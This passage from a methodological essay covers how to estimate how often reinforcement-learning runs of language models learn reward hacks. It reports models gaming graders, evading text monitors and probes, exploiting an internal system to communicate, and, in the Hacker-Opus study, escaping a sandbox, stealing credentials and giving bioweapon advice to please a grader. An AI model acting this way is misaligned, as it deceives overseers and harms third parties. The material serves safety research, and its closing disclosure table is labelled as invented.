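The seed-by-seed results of Jiang and colleagues make it possible to calculate the correlation for real training runs. Each of the ten models trained without a penalty attempted the same 60 test problems. If a program that passes the visible test but fails a hidden one counts as a hack, the ten models hacked 58, 0, 57, 55, 58, 0, 59, 59, 53 and 5 times, a total of 404 hacks in 600 attempts. A one-way analysis of variance, which *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* also uses for yes-or-no outcomes, then takes four steps:

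1. The variance of the ten rates, multiplied by 60, is 11.99. This is the mean square between runs.
2. The average variance of attempts within a run is 0.041. This estimates W.
3. Subtracting the second figure from the first and dividing by 60 gives 0.199. This estimates B.
4. The intraclass correlation is 0.199 / (0.199 + 0.041), or 0.83.

The design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.83, or about 50, so the 600 attempts estimate the average over possible runs about as precisely as 12 independent attempts would. By contrast, patients at the same clinic are usually only slightly alike. With a correlation of 0.02, 600 measurements grouped the same way would be as precise as about 275 independent ones.

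Treating the 600 attempts as independent would give an average hacking rate of 67% with a 95% interval of 64% to 71%. Using the separate rates of the ten runs instead gives an interval of 35% to 99%.

The estimates of B and W also show how a laboratory should divide its testing effort. This table applies the variance formula to different numbers of runs and episodes:

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error of the average (percentage points) |
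|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 44.7 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 4.5 |

Six episodes from each of ten models give a far better estimate of the average than a million episodes from one model. A tester with only one model could not have filled in this table, because its values depend on an estimate of B from several runs.

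In these results, nearly all the variation between runs comes from whether a run learned the hack. The seven models that learned it hacked in 88% to 98% of attempts, and the intraclass correlation among those seven is only about 0.01. Any one of them would therefore have given a good estimate of h, but not a useful estimate of p. This may not hold elsewhere. In the ten runs with a penalty, the two that counted as hacking had rates of 33% and 85%. The correlation across all ten was 0.32, which makes their 600 attempts worth about 30 independent ones, and most of that correlation is due to the run at 85%.

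An intraclass correlation from ten runs is only a rough estimate. If all ten unpenalized models had hacked at rates like those of the seven, the estimate would have been close to zero even if p were well below 100%. With a p of 70%, all ten models would hack at such rates in about 3% of such experiments.

The calculation also treats the 60 problems as fixed. Every model attempted the same problems, so an unusually easy or hard set could shift all ten rates together. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this situation. It resamples the seeds, as in the intervals described earlier, and separately resamples the test examples, so the spread of the resulting averages includes uncertainty from both.

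*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends a similar method, which resamples the test data separately for each seed and pools all the scores into one interval. The pooled interval shows where a single new model might score, while the Multi-Bootstrap shows how precisely the average is known. For the ten unpenalized runs, the pooled interval would be 0% to 100%, because some models never hacked and others almost always did.

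Ignoring which run each sample came from can also make more complicated results look more certain than they are. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues penalized hacks with a detector that looked only at the words in the code. The models learned to evade it, mostly by leaving out comments. The researchers tested the detector on 344 hacks and 1,233 honest solutions from late in training, but most of the hacks came from a few of the eight seeds. When they resampled whole seeds, the interval for the detector's accuracy score ran from 0.08 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector clearly failed in the runs where the model learned to evade it, but these data are not enough to estimate reliably how often that would happen in a new run.

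### Selection before release

The interval of 2.5% to 100% assumes that the tested model is a random draw from the models the training procedure could have produced. This assumption is reasonable if a researcher trains one model and reports the result whatever it is. It is much less reasonable for a released model, because developers watch training and intervene.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such intervention. In February 2026, the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits, and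 changed the training environments (the tasks, graders and software in which the model practices) to keep it from learning them again.

Anthropic's final model therefore doesn't represent what the original procedure would have produced, and the resumed training isn't a repeat of the three days that Anthropic discarded. Resuming from the same checkpoint several times, with new seeds and unchanged environments, would have shown how often training from that point leads to these habits, but it would have meant deliberately repeating a known mistake.

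A final hacking rate from a run that the developer rolled back can't be interpreted in the same way as one from a run where the developer only patched the vulnerabilities and kept training. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months before a crash in early July 2026 exposed them. OpenAI removed the models' administrator access and fixed the vulnerabilities but continued the training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

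A simple calculation shows how much screening could matter. Suppose a developer detects a hacking run with probability d, discards it and trains again from scratch, and never discards a clean run. The chance that the released model hacks is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If half of all training runs produce a model that hacks, and the developer catches 80% of those models before release, about 17% of released models hack. An outsider who saw only the released models would conclude that training rarely goes wrong.

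Selection can also make the released model more likely to be one that hacks. Suppose a developer trains five models, each with a 20% chance of learning the hack, and releases the one with the highest score on a benchmark that the hack also exploits. If a model that hacks always outscores one that doesn't, the released model has a 67% chance of being one that hacks, because that is the chance that at least one of the five learned the hack.

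Screening is hard to correct for because nobody outside the company knows d, and the company may not know it either. Anthropic reports that it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. More recently, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. In a later assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says the incidents revealed more severe misalignment than its audits before release had.

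One could define the training procedure more broadly to include monitoring, rollbacks and the choice of checkpoint. A released model is then one draw from this larger procedure, and p is the chance that the released model hacks. That is arguably the more useful number for the public. But a company seldom repeats this procedure exactly, because it changes its environments and monitoring in response to what it finds. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put those back only after fixing them.

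Researchers select models too. Golechha and colleagues illustrate their results with hacking and misalignment rates for a run they describe as "one of our most misaligned models". They disclose the choice, but a reader who took the run as typical would overestimate both rates.

A well-known model can be unusual even without deliberate selection. Sellam and colleagues compared the original BERT with their 25 reproductions. The original scored within the reproductions' range on most tasks, but it beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a text. The researchers suggest that both chance and small differences in the training setup may be responsible. Many papers about BERT used only the original model, so some of their findings may not apply to other models trained in nearly the same way.

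### Successive models from one developer

The behavior of successive models from one developer often has a common cause, and one model may even learn the behavior from another. If three successive releases all hack, they may therefore not be three independent runs from which to estimate p.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, but in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

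The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy setting. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favors a verbal habit, the model produces it more often, and some of those outputs become fine-tuning data that reinforces it. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before the company discovered the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting.

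GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all had the habit, but they aren't three independent observations of how often training produces it. If the outcomes of three related models have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent runs under the effective sample size formula. If they all inherit the habit from the same source, they count as one. A reward hack could spread in the same way if a developer fine-tunes a new model on an older model's successful solutions without removing those that used the hack.

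Successive models also come from different training procedures. Anthropic found that biased reasoning has decreased across its production models and thinks updated training environments are responsible. If that is correct, each model came from a procedure with a different p. A falling rate across releases can be good evidence that a company is making progress, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company trained any one of those models again.

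### Objections about deployment and cost

For decisions about a released model, users need only that model's own hacking rate. The average over training runs would be a worse guide. In the unpenalized runs of Jiang and colleagues, the average hacking rate was 67%, but each model's own rate was either at least 88% or at most 8%.

A released model's hacking rate is no longer a direct measurement once the developer replaces the model. A company that approves a coding assistant because its hacking rate is 1% may receive a new version a few months later under the same product name. The company can't be certain that the old result holds for the new model, even if the developer changed only the seed. It can test again, which costs far less than repeating the training. Users therefore depend on p mainly when they approve a product once and accept later versions without testing them.

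Developers can object that training a model several times is too expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open language models for research, considered training several copies of each model. It rejected 25 seeds as "ruinously expensive", at about $10 million for computing, and trained one copy of each instead. Training one of the largest models once now costs far more than $10 million.

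This is a good reason not to demand 25 repeats of a frontier training run, but it doesn't make the single run more informative. A cheaper option is to start several runs from the same pretrained model and repeat only the reinforcement learning. This shows how much of the variation arises in that stage, but not what difference a new pretraining run would make.

A developer with only one run can also make a narrower claim. When a new method beats an older one by some percentage, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* recommends stating that the gain applies to systems trained on one specific training set, unless the researchers have retrained both methods on different samples of training data. Similarly, a developer studying reward hacking can report that this model hacked in 20% of episodes, without claiming that the training method produces models that hack 20% of the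 time.

### Many environments inside one run

A more promising objection is that a large training run contains many small experiments. A model may train in hundreds of environments, some of which have their own loophole. If it learns to exploit 30 of 100 loopholes, the run appears to provide 100 trials of whether training teaches a hack.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's production environments that were known to be hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to hack and also misbehaved in new situations. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. It appeared aligned when a test had no clear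 grader and misbehaving would not earn a high reward.

The starting checkpoint never carried out unauthorized attacks in these tests, so comparing it with the trained model gives good evidence that the additional training changed the model's behavior. Using 80 environments also makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of one grader. But there is only one Hacker-Opus, so the experiment can't show whether nine in ten repeats of the training would produce a model that attacks other organizations' systems, or only one in ten. The researchers appropriately claim only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

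The number of environments overstates the number of independent trials because all of them update the same weights. A model that learns to look for the grader's files in one environment may try the same thing in the next. The spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy setting shows that a habit can cross from the condition that rewards it to others that don't. If outcomes in different environments are correlated within a run, 80 environments are worth fewer than 80 independent trials:

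| Correlation between environments | Independent trials that 80 environments are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

A single run can't show which row applies. If the model hacks in 60 of 80 environments, it may have found the loopholes independently because they are easy to find. Or it may have acquired a general tendency to hack by chance early in training and carried it over to most of the environments. In that case, another run might not acquire the tendency and might hack in only ten. Telling these explanations apart requires an estimate of how much the number of hacked environments varies between runs, and B is again unknown.

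Results from separate environments still show which loopholes a developer should fix first and whether hacking in the tested model is concentrated in a few environments or widespread. If the model learns to hack in one environment but not in a similar one, comparing the two may reveal why. Timing can also provide evidence of transfer, for instance if hacking begins in many environments soon after the model discovers its first loophole.

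Developers may already have better data for estimating p. Anthropic chose the 80 environments because a model had hacked them during at least one real training run or because a review had found them hackable. Developers often reuse environments, so their monitoring records could show how many runs used each one and in how many of those the model learned to hack it. The runs would involve different models and somewhat different procedures, and some of the models would be related. But finding that the model learned to hack an environment in, for example, three of the seven runs that used it would give a count of training runs, which episodes from one model cannot provide.

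## Judging a fix when some runs hack and others do not

A change to training can lower the average hacking rate in several ways. Fewer runs may learn the hack (a lower p), or the runs that learn it may use it less often (a lower h). The hack may also emerge too late to appear before training ends, or the model may collapse and stop doing anything useful. Suppose that without a fix, eight of ten runs learn a hack and use it in 80% of episodes, while the other two never use it. The average is 64%. Each of these fixes halves it:

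| Effect of the fix | The ten runs when training ends | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Lower p | 4 hack in 80% of episodes, 6 never hack | 32% |
| Lower h | 8 hack in 40% of episodes, 2 never hack | 32% |
| Later onset | 4 hack in 80% of episodes, 4 would start if training continued, 2 never hack | 32% |
| Collapse | 4 hack in 80% of episodes, 4 can't do the task, 2 never hack | 32% |

A developer who tests every model before release has six clean ones to choose from in the first case and only two in the second. Later onset and collapse both look like a lower p, so someone has to train for longer to rule out later onset and check how well the models do the task to rule out collapse.

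### Three runs per fix

*Steering RL Training* reports both the number of runs that hacked and the average hacking rate, which is unusual. It trained three models per condition for 200 steps and tested each on 113 new problems, with ten answers per problem. A run counts as hacked if hacks outnumber correct solutions within a training step.

Most of the fixes use a monitor that flags hacks during training. A penalty takes away the reward for a correct solution when the monitor flags an answer. Screening leaves flagged answers out of the update altogether. The post tried both with five monitors: an exact check against the real tests, two versions of that check with some verdicts flipped to make it 90% or 70% accurate, a probe, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. These are some of the results:

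| Training | Runs that hacked | Average hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 3 of 3 | 79% |
| Penalty, exact monitor | 0 of 3 | About 0% |
| Screening, exact monitor | 0 of 3 | 0.9% |
| Penalty, probe | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Penalty, 90% accurate monitor | 1 of 3 | 15% |

Screening worked less well with imperfect monitors. One of three runs hacked with the probe and two of three with the judge.

The 15% in the last row probably means one run at about 45% and two near zero. Compared with no fix, the estimate of p fell from 100% to 33% and the estimate of h from 79% to 45%. The 45% comes from a single run, which may still have been learning the hack when training stopped.

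The post also attributes that run's failure to hacks the monitor missed. A correct solution earned 3 points and the right format another 0.5, so a hack the monitor caught earned 0.5 and one it missed earned 3.5. If the monitor misses one hack in ten, hacks earn 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 that most wrong answers earn. Around step 50, the monitor missed a few hacks, which raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all answers. By about step 100, roughly 20% of answers were hacks.

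The other two runs used the same rewards, so hacking would have earned more reward than failing there too. They may have avoided learning to hack only because too few hacks got past the monitor early on, and a longer run might have ended differently. By the post's calculation, a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, though it would also have increased the punishment for honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake. This reasoning about rewards is a better basis for distrusting the smaller penalty than the fact that one run in three hacked.

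The post's criterion can also make a fix look worse if the fix harms the model's coding. The starting model solved about 20% of the training problems, or about 51 of the 256 answers in a step, so a run would need at least 52 hacks in one step to count as hacked. If a penalty halved the number of correct answers, 26 hacks would be enough. A fixed cut-off, such as hacks in 20% of answers, avoids this problem.

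Some fixes can succeed even if the model hacks during training. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt that encourages the hack during training and removes it afterwards, in the hope that the model will associate hacking with the prompt. In the post, every inoculated run was expected to hack during training, and all but one did. Success depends on how often the model hacks without the prompt. Some runs had low rates, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The relevant p for such a fix is the chance that the model still hacks after the prompt is removed.

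### What the significance test compares

*Steering RL Training* tests each fix against a baseline of models trained without the loophole. For each test problem, it averages the 30 scores from three seeds and ten answers. It then compares the two sets of averages with a paired t-test across problems and calls a difference significant if its P-value is below 0.01. (A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. It has nothing to do with the emergence probability p.)

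The test measures how much the difference varies from problem to problem, but averaging the scores from three seeds removes the variation between runs. A significant result therefore means that these three models would probably also differ from the three baseline models on other problems of the same kind, not that three models from new training runs would.

Suppose the three runs with the 90% accurate monitor hacked in 0%, 0% and 45% of answers, and the baseline runs never hacked. If the one hacking run hacked equally often on every problem, the average difference would be about 30 times its standard error. If it always hacked on 45% of the problems and never on the rest, the ratio would still be about 10. Both ratios are far beyond the threshold for significance, but a t-test on the six run rates gives a ratio of exactly 1 and a P-value of about 0.37, because two of the three runs with the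 monitor were no different from the baseline.

This is pseudo-replication, and the usual remedy is to reduce each run to a single rate before comparing the groups. The post does treat runs as the unit of analysis when it compares how well the models coded after training. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved a share of problems 2.3 percentage points higher than those trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3 points).

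The post counts a fix as successful if its hacking rate is not significantly higher than the baseline's. A fix with no hacks in three runs passes this test, but the exact 95% interval for p is then 0% to 71%, so the data are also compatible with a fix under which most new runs would hack.

### Testing run counts

Fisher's exact test compares the number of runs that hack in two groups. Suppose all three runs without a fix hack and none of the three runs with it do. If the fix had no effect, every set of three runs would have been equally likely to be the three that hacked. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six. One puts all the hacks in the group without the fix, and another, equally extreme, puts them all in the group with it, so the P-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

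An experiment with three runs per group can never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, because even its most extreme possible result has a higher P-value. With four runs per group, the P-value of the most extreme result is 0.03, and with five it is 0.008.

The less extreme results in the post are even weaker evidence. For the 90% accurate monitor, one hacked run against three gives a P-value of 0.40. The probe did better than this monitor although it was only about 80% accurate during training. The post suggests that the probe may have picked up early signs of hacking. That is possible, but the difference is zero hacked runs against one, which gives a P-value of 1, because a single hack among six runs has to fall in one group or the other. The same kind of comparison could also suggest that a less accurate monitor works better, since none of the runs penalized with the 70% accurate monitor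 ended above 20%.

Pooling conditions gives larger groups to compare. Over all five monitors, hacking ended above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. Penalties may suppress hacking better, but chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.33). The evidence that monitoring of some kind helps is much stronger. Five of the 30 monitored runs ended above 20%, compared with all three runs without a fix (P = 0.01). The pooled result doesn't show which of the ten combinations of monitor and method would work again.

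A larger control group also helps, and every fix in the study can share it. In the later experiment by Wong and colleagues, all ten runs without a countermeasure hacked on the hard problems. If ten such runs had served as the control here, three runs with a fix and no hacking would have given a P-value of 0.003.

A significance threshold is arguably too strict for this kind of evidence. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand in both groups, and all three runs without the fix hacked while none of the three with it did, the probability that the fix lowers p would be about 99%. It would be unreasonable to dismiss such a fix. But the same calculation gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 60% for p with the fix, so three runs per group can provide good evidence that a fix helps while leaving open how much risk remains.

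A result with no hacking is weaker evidence that a fix works when the researcher has tried many fixes. Suppose a researcher tests ten fixes with three runs each, and every fix still leaves a 50% chance that a run hacks. Each fix has a 12.5% chance of producing three runs without hacking, and the chance that at least one fix does so is 74%. The researcher should therefore run the best fix again with new seeds before recommending it.

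### Ten runs per group

The honeypot experiment by Jiang and colleagues has ten seeds per group, enough for a more informative test. By their criterion, seven runs hacked without the penalty and two with it. Fisher's test gives a P-value of 0.07, so even a fall from 70% to 20% isn't quite significant.

If we instead count the runs that ended "alive and honest", there is one without the penalty and seven with it (P = 0.02). This result is stronger because the count treats collapse as a failure, and two runs collapsed without the penalty while one collapsed with it. Counting alive and honest runs tests whether the penalty makes a usable model more likely, while counting hacked runs tests whether it makes hacking less likely. A researcher should choose between the two counts before seeing the results.

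The same is true of the cut-off. These are the P-values for the five criteria applied to the 20 runs earlier:

| Criterion | Hacked without penalty | Hacked with penalty | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap above 0.1 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Gap above 0.2 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Gap above 0.3 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 |
| At least half of all attempts are hacks | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.02 |
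| Hacks outnumber full solutions | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.005 |

Someone free to choose the criterion afterwards could report either no effect or a highly significant one.

Testing the rates directly avoids the need for a cut-off. The average gap fell from 67% to 22%. If each run counts once, that difference is 2.8 standard errors, with a P-value of about 0.01. If all 1,200 attempts counted as independent, it would be about 16 standard errors. The run-level test supports the claim that the penalty lowers the average gap, but it doesn't show whether p or h fell.

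The share of runs that hacked fell from 70% to 20%. The average gap fell from 95% to 59% among those runs and rose from 3% to 12% among the others. If only the share of hacking runs had changed, the overall average gap would have been 21%, almost the same as the actual 22%, because the other two changes nearly canceled out. The rise among the other runs may be mostly due to ordinary bugs, because the penalized models wrote many more genuine solutions. If so, nearly half of the remaining 22% isn't reward hacking.

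### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on how large a change the experiment should be able to detect. Suppose a fix really does lower p from 70% to 20%. This table shows how often an experiment would find a significant difference, using Fisher's test with a threshold of 0.05:

| Runs per group | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 43% |
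| 18 | 83% |

An experiment with ten runs per group would be more likely to miss this large effect than to detect it. Researchers usually aim for at least an 80% chance of detection, which here takes 18 runs per group, or 36 in total. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of runs that hack, would take over 200 runs per group.

A fix is easier to test in a setting where the model always learns the hack without it. If every run learns the hack without the fix and each run has a 20% chance of learning it with the fix, seven runs per group give an 85% chance of a significant result. But that setting may not resemble the one where a developer wants to use the fix, and a fix that works there may be unnecessary elsewhere or have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

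Showing that a fix makes hacking rare is different from showing that it helps. To be 95% confident that p is below 10%, a researcher needs 29 runs with the fix, none of which hack. If one of the 29 runs hacked, the upper limit on p would rise to about 15%.

Training small models this many times is affordable. In *Steering RL Training*, each run that used a probe took about 3.5 hours and cost about $60, so 36 of them would cost about $2,200. Developers of frontier models could test a fix on small models first, then use their few large runs to check for obvious changes.

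### Fixes that work early or late

A fix can stop working partway through training. Jiang and colleagues tested the word-based penalty, which their models learned to evade. Cheating made up 5.6% of passing solutions in training over steps 21 to 120, and 46% over steps 121 to 240. If the study had ended at step 120, the penalty would have seemed to keep hacking rare.

The opposite happened with the weak HackTrace penalty described earlier. Cheating eventually disappeared, so a study that ended early would have underestimated the penalty's effect. Plotting each run separately over time would show both patterns, which a single average at the end would hide.

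Longer training often leaves fewer runs to compare. Late in training, Jiang and colleagues could compare the weak HackTrace penalty with an equally weak self-report penalty on only four pairs of seeds. The cheating share was 50.6 percentage points lower with HackTrace, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 100 points. These figures would result if two pairs differed by 100 points and two by about one point. The interval would then exclude zero only because both small differences happened to favor HackTrace.

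This interval resamples seeds, so it treats the run as the unit, but resampling can't make up for having only four pairs. A simple alternative is to calculate how often a result at least this extreme would occur if the sign of each pair's difference were random. Four pairs have 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible P-value is 2/16, or about 0.13.

### A fix tested on eight seeds

Penalizing answers that a monitor flags can also teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method meant to avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged. GRAFT adds two small sets of new weights, called adapters, to the model. Answers that the monitor flags update only one adapter, and unflagged answers update both. After training, the researchers remove the adapter that learned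 from the flagged answers, which should remove much of the hacking.

They tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code number game, with a monitor that detects only one of several kinds of hack. They first fine-tuned the model on data that included some cheating, partly so that it would discover hacks more consistently. After this, it hacked in 4.7% of attempts. Training with a penalty eliminated the kind of hack that the monitor detects, but the model learned another kind and used it in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have recorded a hacking rate of zero. With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts during training, and in 1.6% after the researchers removed the adapter.

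GRAFT had eight seeds and each alternative had three. Ward and colleagues report averages with standard errors but don't count the runs that hacked. The standard errors still limit how often any one run can have hacked, because with n runs, no single run can be more than n − 1 standard errors from the average. GRAFT's standard error was 0.4 percentage points, so none of its eight runs can have hacked in more than about 4.4% of attempts, or slightly more allowing for rounding, and none would count as a run that hacked by any reasonable criterion.

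For the penalty, the 26% average over three seeds could mean that every run hacked in about a quarter of attempts or that one run hacked in most of them. The comparison with GRAFT depends on which it was:

| Penalty runs that hacked | GRAFT runs that hacked | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0.006 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0.27 |

Sometimes the standard error across runs shows that a single run did nearly all the hacking. Hacking rates can't be negative, so the standard error can equal the average only if all the other runs had a rate of zero. Ward and colleagues tested the three models trained without a fix on a different set of programming problems. The models deleted tests in 1.9% of attempts, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so one model must have done nearly all the deleting, in about 5.7% of its attempts.

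GRAFT also made the runs more alike, which an average alone would not show. Before the researchers removed the adapter, the eight GRAFT models hacked in an average of 39.6% of attempts on those problems, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points between seeds. Removing it lowered the average to 9.9% and the standard deviation to 1.0 point, so all eight runs ended close to the model's rate before training, 11.5%.

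Two of the three runs without a fix collapsed, and the average share of problems they solved honestly fell far below the starting model's. Almost any fix that prevented collapse would look good compared with these runs, so the starting model is a better reference. The share of problems solved with GRAFT was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

Ward and colleagues also tried a version of GRAFT on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using recorded solutions instead of reinforcement learning. When a prompt told the models to hack, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the 99 test tasks, while the untrained model hacked on about 30%. Each method had only one training run, which the paper lists as a limitation. The published intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs, so they don't measure how often another run would produce a model that hacks.

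## What a report should contain to separate the two numbers

Readers can use a count of training runs to estimate the emergence probability, p, only if they know which runs it includes and how the researchers judged them. Anyone who has trained several models already has most of this information in their logs.

### Eight items

A report on models trained with the same procedure should give:

1. The number of runs started, finished, stopped early, rolled back and excluded, with reasons.
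2. What differed between the runs.
3. The criterion for having learned the hack, fixed before the results came in.
4. The number of runs that met the criterion, with an exact interval.
5. Each run's own hacking rate and the number of test episodes behind it.
6. The onset in each run that met the criterion, and the last training step of each run that didn't.
7. The number of collapsed runs, as a separate outcome.
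8. How the developer chose the checkpoint that it released or tested.

The first item matters because the runs a developer stops early are often the ones that went wrong. Suppose a developer starts ten runs, stops four when they begin to hack, and finds that one of the six finished runs learned the hack. Counting only the finished runs gives an estimate of 17% for p, but five of the ten runs learned the hack.

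Jiang and colleagues account for missing test results in their comparison of monitoring penalties. They trained 16 seeds with each of two penalties but had test results for only 11 of each, because they added the periodic tests after launching the first runs. To show that this didn't bias the comparison, they compared cheating during training, which they had recorded for every seed. With the HackTrace penalty, cheating made up 2.2% of passing solutions in the seeds without test results and 2.9% in the others. With the self-report penalty, the figures were 2.3% and 2.5%.

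### What varied between runs

"Averaged over 20 seeds" can describe 20 trained models or one model tested 20 times. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems with 20 seeds each, and the standard deviation of a model's score was between 5 and 15 percentage points. Those seeds controlled only how answers were sampled during testing.

One conference checklist, which *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces, already includes instructions to state which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the initial weights or the overall run, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

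Researchers should also report whether they tested a fix on the same seeds they used to develop it. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three runs that had learned to hack, then used it to penalize hacking in ten new runs. Three of the new runs reused the original seeds, and in those the models' internal states did not shift to evade the probe. In the seven runs with new seeds, they did shift, which lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as with a probe trained on unrelated data. The penalty suppressed hacking in both groups, but testing only the reused seeds would have missed the evasion.

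### Criteria and intervals

Wang and colleagues set their 12 pairs of cut-offs for onset in advance. Five of the researchers then checked, in a blinded audit, whether the hack was visible around the chosen steps. Setting the criterion in advance matters most when some runs end near the cut-off. This happened in the ten penalized runs of Jiang and colleagues, where between one and five counted as hacking depending on the criterion.

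The interval should be exact because the usual formula fails with so few runs. If one of ten runs learns the hack, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of −9% to 29% for p, while the exact interval is 0.3% to 45%. If none of three runs learns it, the usual formula gives 0% to 0%. The conference checklist warns against error bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates.

Per-episode rates need better intervals too. When a model attempts each question several times, its results on the same question tend to be similar. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced to many people who test language models, account for this. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package for such calculations, they can be more than three times as large as standard errors that ignore it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language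 Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical published standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Clustering by question improves the interval only for the hacking rate of the one model tested.

### Showing every run

Reinforcement learning researchers have dealt with differences between seeds for years. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked as if they came from different algorithms.

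In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals, along with plots of the share of runs that score above each level. Such a plot works well for hacking because it shows whether a few runs hack often or many hack occasionally. Their other main recommendation, the interquartile mean, does not work well because it averages only the middle half of the scores to keep a few extreme runs from dominating the result. If two of ten runs always hacked and the other eight never did, the interquartile mean would be zero.

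*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is a good example of how to show every run. The researchers trained 100 agents, each with a different seed, to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a line of another color and a yellow gem. They plotted each agent as a dot, showing how often it reached the gem first and how many steps it took. Most agents went for the gem when the line was red, but many of the same agents went for the line when it was green, while others still preferred the gem.

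Plotting two measures also separates an agent that competently pursues the wrong object from one that can't find its way. A report on reward hacking could do the same by plotting each run's hacking rate against its rate of honest solutions. Collapsed runs would then appear in the corner where both rates are near zero. Wong and colleagues instead combine hacking and collapse, counting a run as hacking if its share of correct answers falls below half the starting model's. They regard this as a way of hacking the monitor, which is reasonable, but separate counts would let readers who disagree calculate their own total.

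Chance can affect one behavior in a trained model and leave another unchanged. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. The difference between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe tested. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. A developer who finds similar coding ability across runs can't assume that the resulting models hack at similar rates.

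### A specimen disclosure

The following disclosure covers all eight items. **All of its numbers are invented.**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Procedure | 400 steps of reinforcement learning, starting from one pretrained model |
| Runs | 12 started: 9 finished, 1 stopped for hacking, 1 rolled back for hacking, 1 lost to a hardware fault |
| Differences between runs | Seed only (problem order, initial adapter weights, sampling) |
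| Criterion, fixed before the first run | Successful hacks in at least 20% of training episodes, averaged over 10 steps |
| Runs that met it | 4 of 11, or 36% (95% interval 11% to 69%), excluding the hardware fault |
| Collapsed runs | 1 of 11 (under 5% honest solutions and under 5% hacks) |
| Released model | Final checkpoint of run 5, which had the most honest solutions among the clean runs |

Each run's results come from 500 test episodes. For runs 4 and 9, the developer tested the last checkpoint before it intervened.

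| Run | What happened | Onset (step) | Hacking rate | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished | – | 0.4% | 41% |
| 2 | Finished | 180 | 86.0% | 6% |
| 3 | Finished | – | 0.2% | 39% |
| 4 | Rolled back at step 260 | 250 | 34.0% | 25% |
| 5 | Finished, released | – | 1.0% | 47% |
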